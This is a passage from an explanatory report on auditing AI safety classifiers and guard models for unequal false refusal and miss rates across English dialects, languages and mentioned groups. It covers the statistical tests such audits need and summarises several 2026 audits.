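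A short calculation gives the same answer. The standard error of each rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 points, and the highest and lowest of ten draws from a bell curve are on average about 3.08 standard deviations apart. Multiplying the two gives 9.2. Four times as many requests halve the standard error, and so halve the gap. More groups make it larger, as the simulated gaps show (in percentage points, for a true rate of 10% everywhere):

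| Number of groups | 50 items per group | 100 items | 200 items | 400 items | 800 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Chance can also distort the ratio between two groups' error rates, especially when errors are rare. Suppose an audit tests 1,000 requests from each of ten groups, and the true false refusal rate is 1% for every group. The group with the fewest false refusals will typically have about 5, and the group with the most about 15. An auditor could then report that one group is wrongly refused three times as often as another, even though their true rates are the same.

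Bootstrap intervals, the obvious remedy, fail here. They are computed by resampling each group's items many times and recalculating the gap each time. The gap is the highest rate minus the lowest, so it can never be negative, and in the simulations the interval therefore never included a true gap of zero. When the true gap was 10 points, 95% intervals contained it only 64–76% of the time.

Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead:

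1. For every harmless request in the test, record whether the classifier blocked it.
2. Shuffle these outcomes and deal them out to the groups again, giving each group as many as it had before.
3. Calculate the gap between the best and worst group, and repeat the shuffle a few thousand times.
4. Take the average of the shuffled gaps, which is the gap to expect if the classifier treats everyone equally. The share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

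The auditor then reports the real gap, the expected gap and the difference between them, and does the same for misses. In one comparison, a guard model's false refusal rates differed by 11.2 points across eleven languages, slightly less than the 11.6 points expected by chance.

Shuffling single items is wrong if they are not independent. Test-makers often write one template and fill it in many ways, and a classifier that misreads the template will fail on most of the versions. In that case, the auditor should shuffle whole templates. Sabadin and colleagues had only about 20 templates per language for one kind of hate speech, so the gap expected by chance was about 1.7 times as large as it would have been with independent items. Adding more versions of the same templates would have reduced that gap very little.

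The number of items an audit needs depends on the size of the difference it is meant to detect. If most groups have an error rate of 10%, about 200 items per group give an 80% chance of detecting one group whose rate is 10 percentage points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 per group. Each group needs that many harmless items and that many harmful ones, so an audit of ten groups needs about 4,000 items to detect the larger difference and about 16,000 to detect the smaller one.

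A permutation test can show that some group is worse off without identifying which. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) identifies which groups differ by resampling the data many times, recording the largest error in any group's rate each time, and using those errors to set a single margin for all groups. In its example, the overall false negative rate is 15.8% and the margin is 5.5 points, so the study calls the system inequitable for any group whose rate is below 10.3% or above 21.3%. The smallest group largely determines this margin because its rate is the noisiest, so a test with one tiny group can miss real differences between the large ones.

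### Groups too small to settle anything

In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) audited a classifier that screens TikTok videos for content harmful to children. They rebuilt it from its published description and compared its errors by language on 790 clips. Of these, 482 were in Vietnamese and 234 were in English. The software they used could not confidently identify a language in the other 74.

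That sounds like enough, but only harmless clips count towards a false positive rate, and there were just 200 of them:

| Language | Harmless clips | Wrongly flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 142 | 14 | 9.9% | 6–16% |
| English | 46 | 4 | 8.7% | 3–20% |
| Unidentified | 12 | 2 | 16.7% | 5–45% |

The largest gap, 8 points, is between 2 clips out of 12 and 4 out of 46. One clip more or fewer in the smallest group would have moved its rate by 8 points. The p-value was 0.59, so equal treatment would produce a difference at least this extreme more often than not. Subasi and Chudziak also tested every other pair of groups and applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a researcher runs several tests. The smallest of the six p-values had to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on, and none was close to its threshold.

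This result is not evidence that the classifier is fair. The paper estimates that a test with so few clips had only about an 11% chance of detecting a difference of the size observed. For the test to have an 80% chance, the underlying false positive rate for clips in an unidentified language would have had to be about 45–50%.

An earlier step in the process, which could use all 790 clips, gave firmer evidence. The classifier processes only the first 64 word pieces of the speech and on-screen text in each clip, and Vietnamese takes more pieces than English for the same number of characters. As a result, the classifier processes a median of 57% of the text in a Vietnamese clip and 76% in an English one. This difference was statistically significant, though only narrowly after correction. Nobody has shown that it changes which clips get flagged, but anyone auditing a text classifier with a length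 limit can easily make the same check.

To show that two groups are treated alike, an auditor needs an equivalence test. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) uses one to compare a detector's accuracy on speakers of different sexes, ages and regions. It calculates a 99% confidence interval for the difference between two groups, and counts them as equivalent only if the whole interval lies within 2 percentage points of zero. A small sample gives a wide interval and fails this test, whereas in an ordinary significance test a small sample makes it easier to report no difference. With error rates around 10%, each group needs about 3,000 items to pass the equivalence test, even if the two measured rates are identical.

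### Content that differs between groups

A gap between groups can also be large and statistically significant but still misleading, because the groups' test items differ in other ways. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) shows this with HateCheck, a public set of short English test statements, some hateful and some not. The groups are the people a statement is about, not the people who wrote it. Four language models classified 3,728 statements, each with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless statements) above 0.95.

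One of the models, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But HateCheck doesn't include every kind of statement for every group. Of the model's 13 false positives about Black people, 8 used reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility.

Wang and Song therefore used 421 HateCheck templates in which only the group's name changes across seven groups. For each group they calculated an excess error rate, its error rate minus the average for the other six groups on the same templates. For harmless statements about Black people, GLM's excess was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Although this interval excludes zero, it is weak evidence, because Wang and Song calculated 28 such figures (seven groups for each of four models), and one or two of 28 intervals would exclude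 zero by chance.

The differences in missed hate remained. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. For instance, both models classified "I have so much disdain for these…" as hate speech when it was about trans people, but as personal disdain or dislike when it was about women. Giving the models HateCheck's own definition of hate, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced these gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither reduction was statistically significant. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4 Preview missed more hate against immigrants when given it.

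Matched items, which are identical except for the group, show whether a classifier reacts to the group itself, but not how often it blocks the group's members in practice. A classifier that blocks reclaimed slurs harms the people who use them, even if its error rates on identical templates are equal. A safety classifier might also treat the same sentence alike from a nurse and an accountant and still block nurses far more often, because nurses ask more about overdoses. An audit therefore needs matched items to look for the cause of unequal treatment, and a sample of each group's real requests to measure how often each group is blocked.

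Machine translation is the cheapest way to get the same test items in twenty languages, but it can make a classifier's error rates look more equal across languages than they are. Sabadin and colleagues object that translated items test how a system handles translated text, "which is not how people speak." Translation tends to remove slang, mixed languages and informal spelling, the features most likely to cause errors. Developers of multilingual guard models also rely heavily on machine-translated English data for training, so a translated test resembles the models' training data.

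### Errors too rare to count

The sample sizes above assume error rates of about 10%. Deployed safety classifiers can have far lower false refusal rates, and then a test that finds no errors proves little. Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 harmless requests from one group and the classifier blocks none. If the true rate were r, the chance of this would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when r is 0.1%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%. (The general rule is to divide 3 by the number of items.)

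The finished system that Cunningham and colleagues described flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's traffic. A group flagged at twice that rate would have a false refusal rate of up to 0.1%, which an auditor could not rule out even after seeing no blocks in 3,000 requests. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05%, the auditor would need about 47,000 harmless requests from each of the two groups, too many to write by hand.

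An operator can use its logs to measure how often its classifier wrongly blocks a group's requests. At low block rates, 47,000 requests produce only a few dozen blocks, so reviewers can read every blocked request, count the harmless ones, and divide by the group's total number of requests. This works for groups that the operator can identify, such as the users of a language or the employees of a business customer, but much less well for dialects. It does not work for misses, because the harmful requests that got through are scattered among millions of harmless ones. To measure misses, the auditor still needs test requests written for the purpose.

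A smaller test can suffice at a lower threshold, where errors are more common. But the result may not hold at the real threshold, which only the highest-scoring harmless requests reach. In the invented example, the ratio between the two groups' false refusal rates grew as the threshold rose, so a test at a lower threshold would have made the classifier look fairer than it was. Linghu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in face recognition. Balancing the training data can improve the groups' average scores for pairs of different people, but false matches come from the extreme scores, where the groups may still differ.

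## What audits have found for dialects and languages

Most published safety evaluations give a single score per system, as Sabadin and colleagues point out, so there is little evidence on how often a classifier wrongly blocks people who write in a particular dialect or language. Two audits from 2026 report rates for both false refusals and missed harmful text, one for five dialects of English and the other for eleven languages. Each found large differences between groups, but a group that got more false refusals from one system often got fewer from another, or had more of its harmful text missed instead.

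### Five dialects of English

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters that screen the prompts people type into image generators. They took 2,216 harmful prompts from a collection of risky prompts and 2,400 harmless ones from captions of everyday photographs, all in standard American English. A language model, GPT-5.4, then rewrote all 4,616 prompts in African American, Chicano (spoken by many Mexican Americans), Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. This produced 23,080 dialect prompts, each paired with a standard English prompt for the same picture.

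Each of the three filters kept the same threshold throughout. NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier, flags a prompt at a score of 0.5. LatentGuard measures how closely a prompt resembles a set of harmful concepts and flags it when the similarity score is above about 9. The third filter is OpenAI's moderation service. The table gives each filter's false refusal rate (FRR) and miss rate.

| | NSFW-T: FRR | NSFW-T: miss rate | LatentGuard: FRR | LatentGuard: miss rate | OpenAI: FRR | OpenAI: miss rate |
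|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 28.4% | 3.8% | 62.7% | 0.21% | 70.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 11.9% | 8.1% | 47.6% | 0.09% | 73.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 23.9% | 2.8% | 54.8% | 0.21% | 71.8% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 25.9% | 8.6% | 58.1% | 0.25% | 71.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 30.6% | 1.3% | 65.4% | 0.17% | 70.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 26.8% | 6.5% | 58.3% | 0.17% | 74.6% |

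The NSFW-T filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English, about twice that share in African American English and nearly three times that share in Chicano English. One prompt, for a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it, scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. But the rate of wrongly flagged prompts was almost the same for Indian English as for standard English, and only about half as high for Jamaican English.

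LatentGuard missed fewer harmful prompts in every dialect except Indian English than it did in standard English. Kim and colleagues describe it as over-flagging harmful prompts in dialect, but a filter is supposed to flag those. The problem was with harmless prompts in African American and Singaporean English, which LatentGuard flagged more than twice as often as harmless prompts in standard English.

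OpenAI's service rarely flagged a harmless prompt in any dialect, but it missed 70% of harmful prompts in standard English, probably because a prompt can describe a disturbing picture without using abusive language. It missed slightly more in four of the five dialects. The largest increase, for Jamaican English, was only 4.6 percentage points, but it was statistically significant. Because the prompts came in pairs, Kim and colleagues could use McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where the filter flagged one version and not the other, and can detect smaller differences than a comparison of unrelated samples.

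The service had the same weakness in two other languages. It missed 68.1% of the harmful prompts in standard German and 75.9% in Bavarian. For Arabic, the miss rates were 72.3% in Modern Standard Arabic and 74.8% in Egyptian Arabic. False refusals again stayed close to zero.

Kim and colleagues also tried PromptGuard, which has no threshold. It adds a learned safety instruction to the numbers that represent the prompt, to steer the image generator away from harmful content. By their measure, it spoiled the image for about 20% of the harmless prompts in standard English and 40–50% in each dialect, including Indian English, on which NSFW-T had done no worse than on standard English. The measure is rough because it counts any image that matches its prompt much less well than before, even if only its style or layout changed.

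### Whether the filters react to dialect or to any unfamiliar text

A filter trained mostly on standard English might behave erratically on any unusual text, including a badly typed prompt. To test this, Kim and colleagues made a third version of each prompt by adding random typos to the standard English one. They used CLIP, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers whose similarity can be calculated, to measure how much the dialect version differed from the standard English one. Then they adjusted the number of typos until the misspelled version differed by the same amount.

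Typos changed NSFW-T's false refusal rate by less than half a percentage point, while Chicano English raised it by 28 points. In one example, a harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in African American English. Typos made NSFW-T miss more harmful prompts, whereas most of the dialects made it miss fewer. NSFW-T was clearly reacting to something in the dialect versions other than their unfamiliarity.

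For the other two filters, unfamiliarity explains much more. Typos raised LatentGuard's false refusal rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, and no dialect raised it by more than 1.4 points beyond what typos did. For OpenAI's service, typos matched to Jamaican English account for 2.8 of the 4.6 points that the dialect added to the miss rate, and typos matched to African American English account for 1.2 of 3.1 points. An operator who found these errors might therefore do better to make the classifier handle irregular text in general than to treat dialect as a separate problem.

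The control cannot rule out that the rewriting added something. No native speaker wrote or checked the dialect prompts. Kim and colleagues had a second model translate them back into standard English, and an automated judge found that 98.5% still had the same content as the original. OpenAI's service gave the original and the back-translation the same verdict in 98.9% of pairs. So the prompts mostly kept their meaning, but these checks do not show that anyone writes that way. For example, the skateboard prompt's "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick and stuff", which may reflect how GPT-5.4 renders African American English more than how its speakers write.

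The doubt is greatest for Chicano English, which also showed the largest effect. The harmless prompts in Chicano English had an average CLIP similarity of only 0.61 to their originals, compared with 0.56 between two different harmless prompts from the same category. The false refusal rate of 43.8% is good evidence of how NSFW-T treats the text that GPT-5.4 produced, but much weaker evidence of how often the filter would block real speakers of Chicano English. Kim and colleagues do not claim that their prompts represent any community.

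### Retraining on balanced data

Kim and colleagues then trained new classifiers with the same architecture as NSFW-T to test whether a lack of dialect in the training data could produce such errors. They kept the amount of training data constant and changed only the share in dialect. They put all six versions of each prompt in either the training set or the test set, so that no classifier was tested on a rewording of a prompt it was trained on. They trained each classifier ten times with different random starting points.

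| Share of training prompts in dialect | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-off group | Average difference in false refusal rate from standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
| 0.5% | 97.7% | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
| 1% | 99.95% | 99.5% | 0.1 points |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | 100.0% | 99.95% | 0.0 points |

(A group here is one variety of English combined with one label, such as harmless prompts in Jamaican English.)

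The classifiers trained only on standard English classified 95% of the test prompts correctly but did badly on dialect prompts, almost always by flagging harmless ones. This gap disappeared when the training data contained equal shares of all six varieties, and it nearly disappeared even when only 1% of the training prompts, about 40, were in dialect.

Developers who have very little dialect text can also show the classifier the same few examples more often. When Kim and colleagues tried this with 0.5% of the data in dialect, the average difference fell from 5.2 to 3.0 points. It fell to 2.9 with GroupDRO, a more elaborate method that also trains the classifier to do as well as possible on whichever group it currently handles worst. Kim and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from balanced exposure to the dialects. However, with so little dialect text, the results varied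 so much between training runs, with a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points, that ten runs are too few to establish that either method helps.

The experiment gives little reason to expect that 40 prompts would repair a working safety classifier. The accuracy of almost 100% shows that the test was easy. All the harmful prompts came from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, so a classifier could score well by learning to tell the two collections apart. GPT-5.4 also wrote the dialect prompts in both the training and the test data, and real dialect varies far more than one model's version of it. Real training data may also have wrong labels, because human annotators sometimes mistake dialect for abuse. The experiment does show that training on standard English alone is enough to produce large differences in false refusals, even when the labels are right.

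### Eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on HateCheck and its multilingual counterpart, which covers ten more languages. Native speakers wrote or checked the statements. The harmful items, about 140 per language, were hateful statements without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The harmless items, about 900 per language, looked like hate but weren't, for example because the speaker was quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. In most languages, the three slower systems scored only a sample of about 420 harmless items. Both sets are deliberately difficult, so the error rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary traffic.

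The simplest system was a list of offensive words. The second was a toxicity classifier with a threshold of 0.5. The others were guard models: a small and a larger version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and PolyGuard, with 7 billion. These are the results for English, Arabic and Hindi, with the Hindi written in Latin letters, as people often write it online:

| | English: FRR | English: miss rate | Arabic: FRR | Arabic: miss rate | Hindi: FRR | Hindi: miss rate |
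|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% | 57.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 49.7% | 22.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The word list's Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script, so the list never matched anything. It therefore had no false refusals in Hindi and missed every hateful statement. All three guard models also had their lowest false refusal rate and highest miss rate in Hindi. Measuring only false refusals would make Hindi speakers seem to be treated best.

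The toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the hate in romanised Hindi, compared with 42.1% in English, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless romanised Hindi statements. Its scores differed widely between languages. The typical score for a harmless statement was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a single threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 41.9% of the harmless statements in French and 57.8% in Portuguese, and missed 54.3% of the hate in French and 24.6% in Portuguese.

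Larger guard models did much better in nine of the languages, where average separation (AUC) was 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for both larger models. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54, hardly better than guessing. PolyGuard was trained on 17 languages, including Arabic and Hindi, so official support for a language does not guarantee that a guard model works well in it.

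At a fixed setting, the larger of the two Qwen3Guard models made fewer errors of both kinds in English than the smaller one. In Arabic, its false refusal rate was lower (28.7%, compared with 43.4%), but its miss rate was higher (63.4%, compared with 49.7%). The larger model flagged less Arabic text but was not much better at telling hateful text from harmless text.

People who speak these languages can tell the hateful statements from the harmless ones. Sabadin and colleagues measured this with the labels that individual native speakers gave while HateCheck's test sets were being built. The speakers' balanced accuracy, which can be compared directly with the AUC, was 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi. Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 scored reliably below the native speakers. Three of the other four were in French, where the speakers had labelled more than half of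 the harmless statements as hateful.

The differences between languages in missed hate are too large to be due to chance. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the best and worst languages differed by 68.6 percentage points, when chance alone would produce a gap of about 23.5. For PolyGuard, the gap was 39.3 points against an expected 12.7. But neither model's false refusal rates differed between languages by more than chance would produce. This weakens the paper's conclusion that PolyGuard both over-flags and under-protects Arabic more than almost any other language. The extra false refusals in Arabic may be noise, although the extra misses are well established.

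How the operator interprets a model's verdicts can affect error rates more than the language does. Qwen3Guard has a category between "safe" and "unsafe", called "controversial". Sabadin and colleagues counted only "unsafe" verdicts as flags. When they also counted "controversial" verdicts, the false refusal rate rose to between 78% and 85% in ten of the languages, and to 68% in Hindi.

The test has limits as a guide to choosing a refusal threshold. All its items concern hate speech, and a classifier that misses subtle hate in Arabic may still recognise a request for bomb-making instructions. Developers built the guard models to judge what people ask of a chatbot, but Sabadin and colleagues tested them on isolated hateful statements. The statements in different languages are not translations of one another, so some languages may have harder ones. But none of the eleven languages is truly short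 of training data, and the results could well be worse for languages that are.

All three authors also work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations. This gives them a commercial interest in the paper's argument that safety systems should look for harmful behaviour instead of harmful words. They disclose this interest, did not test any Tuteliq product, and have released every system's output for each item so that others can check the results. The error rates are therefore easier to trust than the broader argument, which the paper presents as a hypothesis and does not test.

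### Text about particular groups

A classifier can treat text differently because of the people it mentions, as well as the dialect it is written in. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three guard models, Meta's Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and the larger Qwen3Guard, on English sentences from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

| Share of sentences flagged | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
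|---|---|---|---|
| Mention transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Mention cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Mention women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Mention men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |

All three models flagged sentences about transgender people about one and a half times as often as sentences about cisgender (not transgender) people, and sentences about women more often than sentences about men. The largest difference was in Llama Guard, which flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for the other regions combined.

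These rates greatly overstate how often the models flag ordinary writing about these groups, and they are not false refusal rates. Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only on sentences that at least one of four older filters had already flagged. One filter, a list of sexual words, matched 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 99.3% of those about Central Americans. Many of the sentences may have come from pornographic pages or advertisements for sex work, so the guard models could have been reacting to the content rather than the group. Each guard model flagged only 1.5% to 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences that none of the older filters had flagged.

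Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences for the audit, deciding whether to remove a document from the data used to train a language model. They would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. That figure is not a reliable error rate for the flags, because a person might reasonably keep a sentence in training data and still not want a chatbot to produce it, and because the sample contained a deliberately large share of sentences on which the systems disagreed. The audit gives an operator good reason to check how a classifier treats mentions of women and transgender people, but only matched sentences could show that the group itself causes the difference.

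Qwen3Guard's rates are higher at least partly because Stranisci and colleagues counted its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe. Sabadin and colleagues found that counting them this way makes the model flag most harmless text that resembles hate speech.

### Evidence of low false refusal rates

OpenAI's service wrongly flagged at most about 0.4% of the harmless prompts in any dialect or language that Kim and colleagues tested. When false refusals are that rare, differences in their rate between groups matter much less. However, the service also missed most of the harmful prompts.

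Developers of the most capable models also report few false refusals. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic found that the model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

That finding concerns refusals by the model itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, and that Fable adds strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Low refusal rates for the model, in any language, don't show whether the classifiers in front of it treat languages alike.

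Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that many models were less safe in English than in languages with little training data, so an operator cannot assume that models are always safest in English.

### The direction of the error depends on the system

NSFW-T blocks too many harmless prompts in African American English, so an operator might raise its refusal threshold for that dialect. The same change to OpenAI's moderation service would make things worse, because that service already misses more harmful prompts in African American English than in standard English and has almost no false refusals to remove. Even within one system, a single correction for all dialects would fail, since NSFW-T flags harmless Chicano English too often and harmless Jamaican English less often than standard English.

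| Group | System | Direction of error | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | NSFW-T | More false refusals | 43.8%, against 15.6% for standard English |
| African American English | NSFW-T | More false refusals, fewer misses | False refusals 32.4% against 15.6%; misses 11.9% against 28.4% |
| Jamaican English | NSFW-T | Fewer false refusals | 8.0%, against 15.6% for standard English |
| African American English | OpenAI moderation | More misses | 73.1%, against 70.0% for standard English |
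| Jamaican English | OpenAI moderation | More misses | 74.6%, against 70.0% for standard English |
| Bavarian | OpenAI moderation | More misses | 75.9%, against 68.1% for standard German |
| Arabic | Qwen3Guard, larger | More misses | 63.4%, against 8.6% for English |
| Arabic | PolyGuard | More misses | 15.9%, against 0.7% for English |
| Romanised Hindi | Qwen3Guard, larger | More misses | 77.1%, against 8.6% for English |
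| Romanised Hindi | Toxicity classifier | Fewer misses | 18.6%, against 42.1% for English |
| Text about transgender people | Llama Guard 3 | More flags, some of them probably correct | 38.1%, against 21.5% for text about cisgender people |
| Text about women | Llama Guard 3 | More flags, some of them probably correct | 30.1%, against 19.4% for text about men |

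## Telling shifted scores from a weaker classifier

A classifier can wrongly block one group's requests more often than another's because of a score shift or weaker separation. A score shift raises the scores of the group's harmful and harmless requests alike, and giving the group its own threshold can cancel it out. With weaker separation, the scores of the group's harmful and harmless requests overlap more. A separate threshold can't fix this, because lowering the group's rate of wrongly blocked requests to match other groups' would let through a larger share of its harmful requests than of theirs.

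### One false refusal rate, two causes

In the invented example, group B's scores were all 0.5 higher than group A's, and its harmful requests averaged 4.5. Suppose instead that they average 3.5. Nothing has changed for B's harmless requests, so an auditor who tests only those gets the same false refusal rate as before and cannot tell the two cases apart. The miss rates differ a great deal:

| | Threshold | False refusal rate | Miss rate |
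|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2.41 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Group B, score shift | 2.41 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Group B, score shift | 2.91 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Group B, weaker separation | 2.41 | 2.8% | 13.8% |
| Group B, weaker separation | 2.91 | 0.8% | 27.8% |
| Group B, weaker separation | 1.91 | 7.9% | 5.6% |

Raising B's threshold by 0.5 brings its false refusal rate down to A's in both cases. If B's scores are shifted, this also makes its miss rate equal to A's. If the classifier separates B's harmful and harmless requests less well, no threshold gives B both of A's error rates. Raising the threshold by 0.5 doubles B's miss rate to 27.8%, five times A's. Lowering it to 1.91 instead would equalise the miss rates, but the classifier would then block 7.9% of B's harmless requests.

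The AUC hardly shows how serious this is, since it is 0.998 for group A and 0.983 for the weaker version of group B. It covers every pair of a harmful and a harmless request, most of which are easy to rank, whereas a strict false refusal target depends on the few harmless requests with the highest scores. A difference of one or two hundredths in AUC between groups can therefore matter a lot.

### Finding the cause

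To tell shifted scores from a weaker classifier, an auditor needs the scores for harmful and harmless items from each group, not only the decisions. The auditor can start by plotting each group's scores, with one curve for harmless items and another for harmful ones. If both of a group's curves are displaced from another group's by the same amount, as Krishnapriya and colleagues found for ResNet's face scores, the unequal error rates come from a shift. If a group's two curves are closer together or wider than another group's, the classifier is worse at separating that group's harmful items from its harmless ones.

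The plot may also suggest the cause of a shift. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a multilingual safety classifier, describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises a request's unsafe score. The developers designed their multilingual training data to remove this shortcut.

The next step is to calculate the AUC within each group. This measures separation but, as in the invented example, does not reveal a shift. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore added comparisons between groups. One is an AUC that compares a group's harmless items with everyone else's harmful ones. They tested an early version of Perspective, a public service that scores how toxic a comment is, on 77,000 sentences made from templates. For sentences containing the word "homosexual", the AUC within the group was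 0.98, so Perspective separated toxic from harmless sentences very well. When they compared harmless sentences containing the word with toxic sentences about others, the AUC was 0.43, which means the harmless sentence scored higher more often than not.

Even that comparison can miss a smaller shift. In the invented example it gives 0.993, which looks fine. A more sensitive measure, from Borkan and colleagues, is the chance that a random harmless item from the group scores higher than a random harmless item from everyone else, minus one half. The same measure is then calculated for harmful items. Comparing B with A, the shift in the invented example gives +0.14 for both. Weaker separation gives +0.14 for harmless requests and −0.14 for harmful ones, because B's harmless requests score too high and its harmful ones too low. So two results with the same sign point to a shift, and opposite signs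 point to weaker separation.

For "homosexual" in the template sentences, the results were +0.50 and +0.33, which again indicates a shift. But Borkan and colleagues also tested Perspective on 450,000 real online comments that people had labelled by the groups mentioned. On these comments, the two results tended to have opposite signs, and the AUC within groups was also lower. An operator who had only the template test might have raised the threshold for comments about gay people, which would have let through more of the abuse aimed at them.

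Many auditors see only decisions, or a single pair of error rates for each group. If one error is higher than another group's and the other is lower, a shift is likely, and if both are higher, separation is weaker. The pair also gives a rough estimate of how far apart the harmful and harmless means lie, in standard deviations:

distance = z(1 − false refusal rate) + z(1 − miss rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the values below it. For group A, the sum is 2.41 + 1.59 = 4, as expected.

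With the error rates that Kim and colleagues measured for the NSFW-T prompt filter, the formula gives 1.58 for standard English, 1.64 for African American English and 0.87 for Chicano English. The extra false refusals in African American English therefore look like the result of shifted scores, and a higher threshold for that dialect could bring both error rates close to those for standard English, but no threshold could do this for Chicano English. The formula assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, perhaps after the scale is stretched, which may not be true of real scores. For the larger Qwen3Guard in English, the formula implies an AUC of 0.92, but Sabadin and colleagues measured 0.84.

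An auditor with data on many languages can also check whether those with more false refusals have fewer misses, as one would expect if scores were shifted by different amounts in different languages. Sabadin and colleagues found this pattern for their toxicity classifier, with a rank correlation of −0.73 across eleven languages. But its AUC ranged from only 0.52 to 0.64. Separate thresholds could make its errors more equal across languages, but it would still be a bad classifier in all of them. For PolyGuard, the correlation was positive, at 0.65 without romanised Hindi and 0.24 with it, so there is no sign that separate thresholds would help.

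The last step is to check calibration in each group by sorting items into bands of similar scores and measuring what share of each band is harmful. If that share is smaller in one language than in another at the same score, the first language's scores are too high relative to the second's. The test set needs a realistic mix of harmful and harmless items, because one that is half harmful will make the same scores look too low.

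Good calibration doesn't prove good separation. If 5% of requests are harmful, a classifier that gives every request a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) found a much milder version of this problem in Jev, a commercial decision model (a language model trained to give a probability for each option in a list). Across three datasets, Jev's calibration on regional languages of Indonesia was better than on Indonesian in two and no worse in the third, but in all three its confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right.

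### Thresholds set in English

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026), the largest test of whether a threshold carries over to other languages, also concerns decision models. It tested 25 of the best open decision models in 14 languages and compared each language with English on the same items, 25,626 in all. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its top answer. An application accepts the answer if the confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a person or a larger model.

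Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. Accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average, while confidence fell by only 1.8, so the models became overconfident. Du and colleagues then set each model's threshold so that 95% of the accepted answers in English were right, and used the same threshold for the other languages. The table shows averages over the 25 models. The AUC is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

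| | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy of accepted answers, English threshold | AUC | Answers accepted, own 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 95.0% | 0.889 | 85% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% | 0.877 | 80% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% | 0.851 | 72% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% | 0.868 | 72% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% | 0.856 | 67% |
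| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% | 0.856 | 62% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% | 0.853 | 60% |

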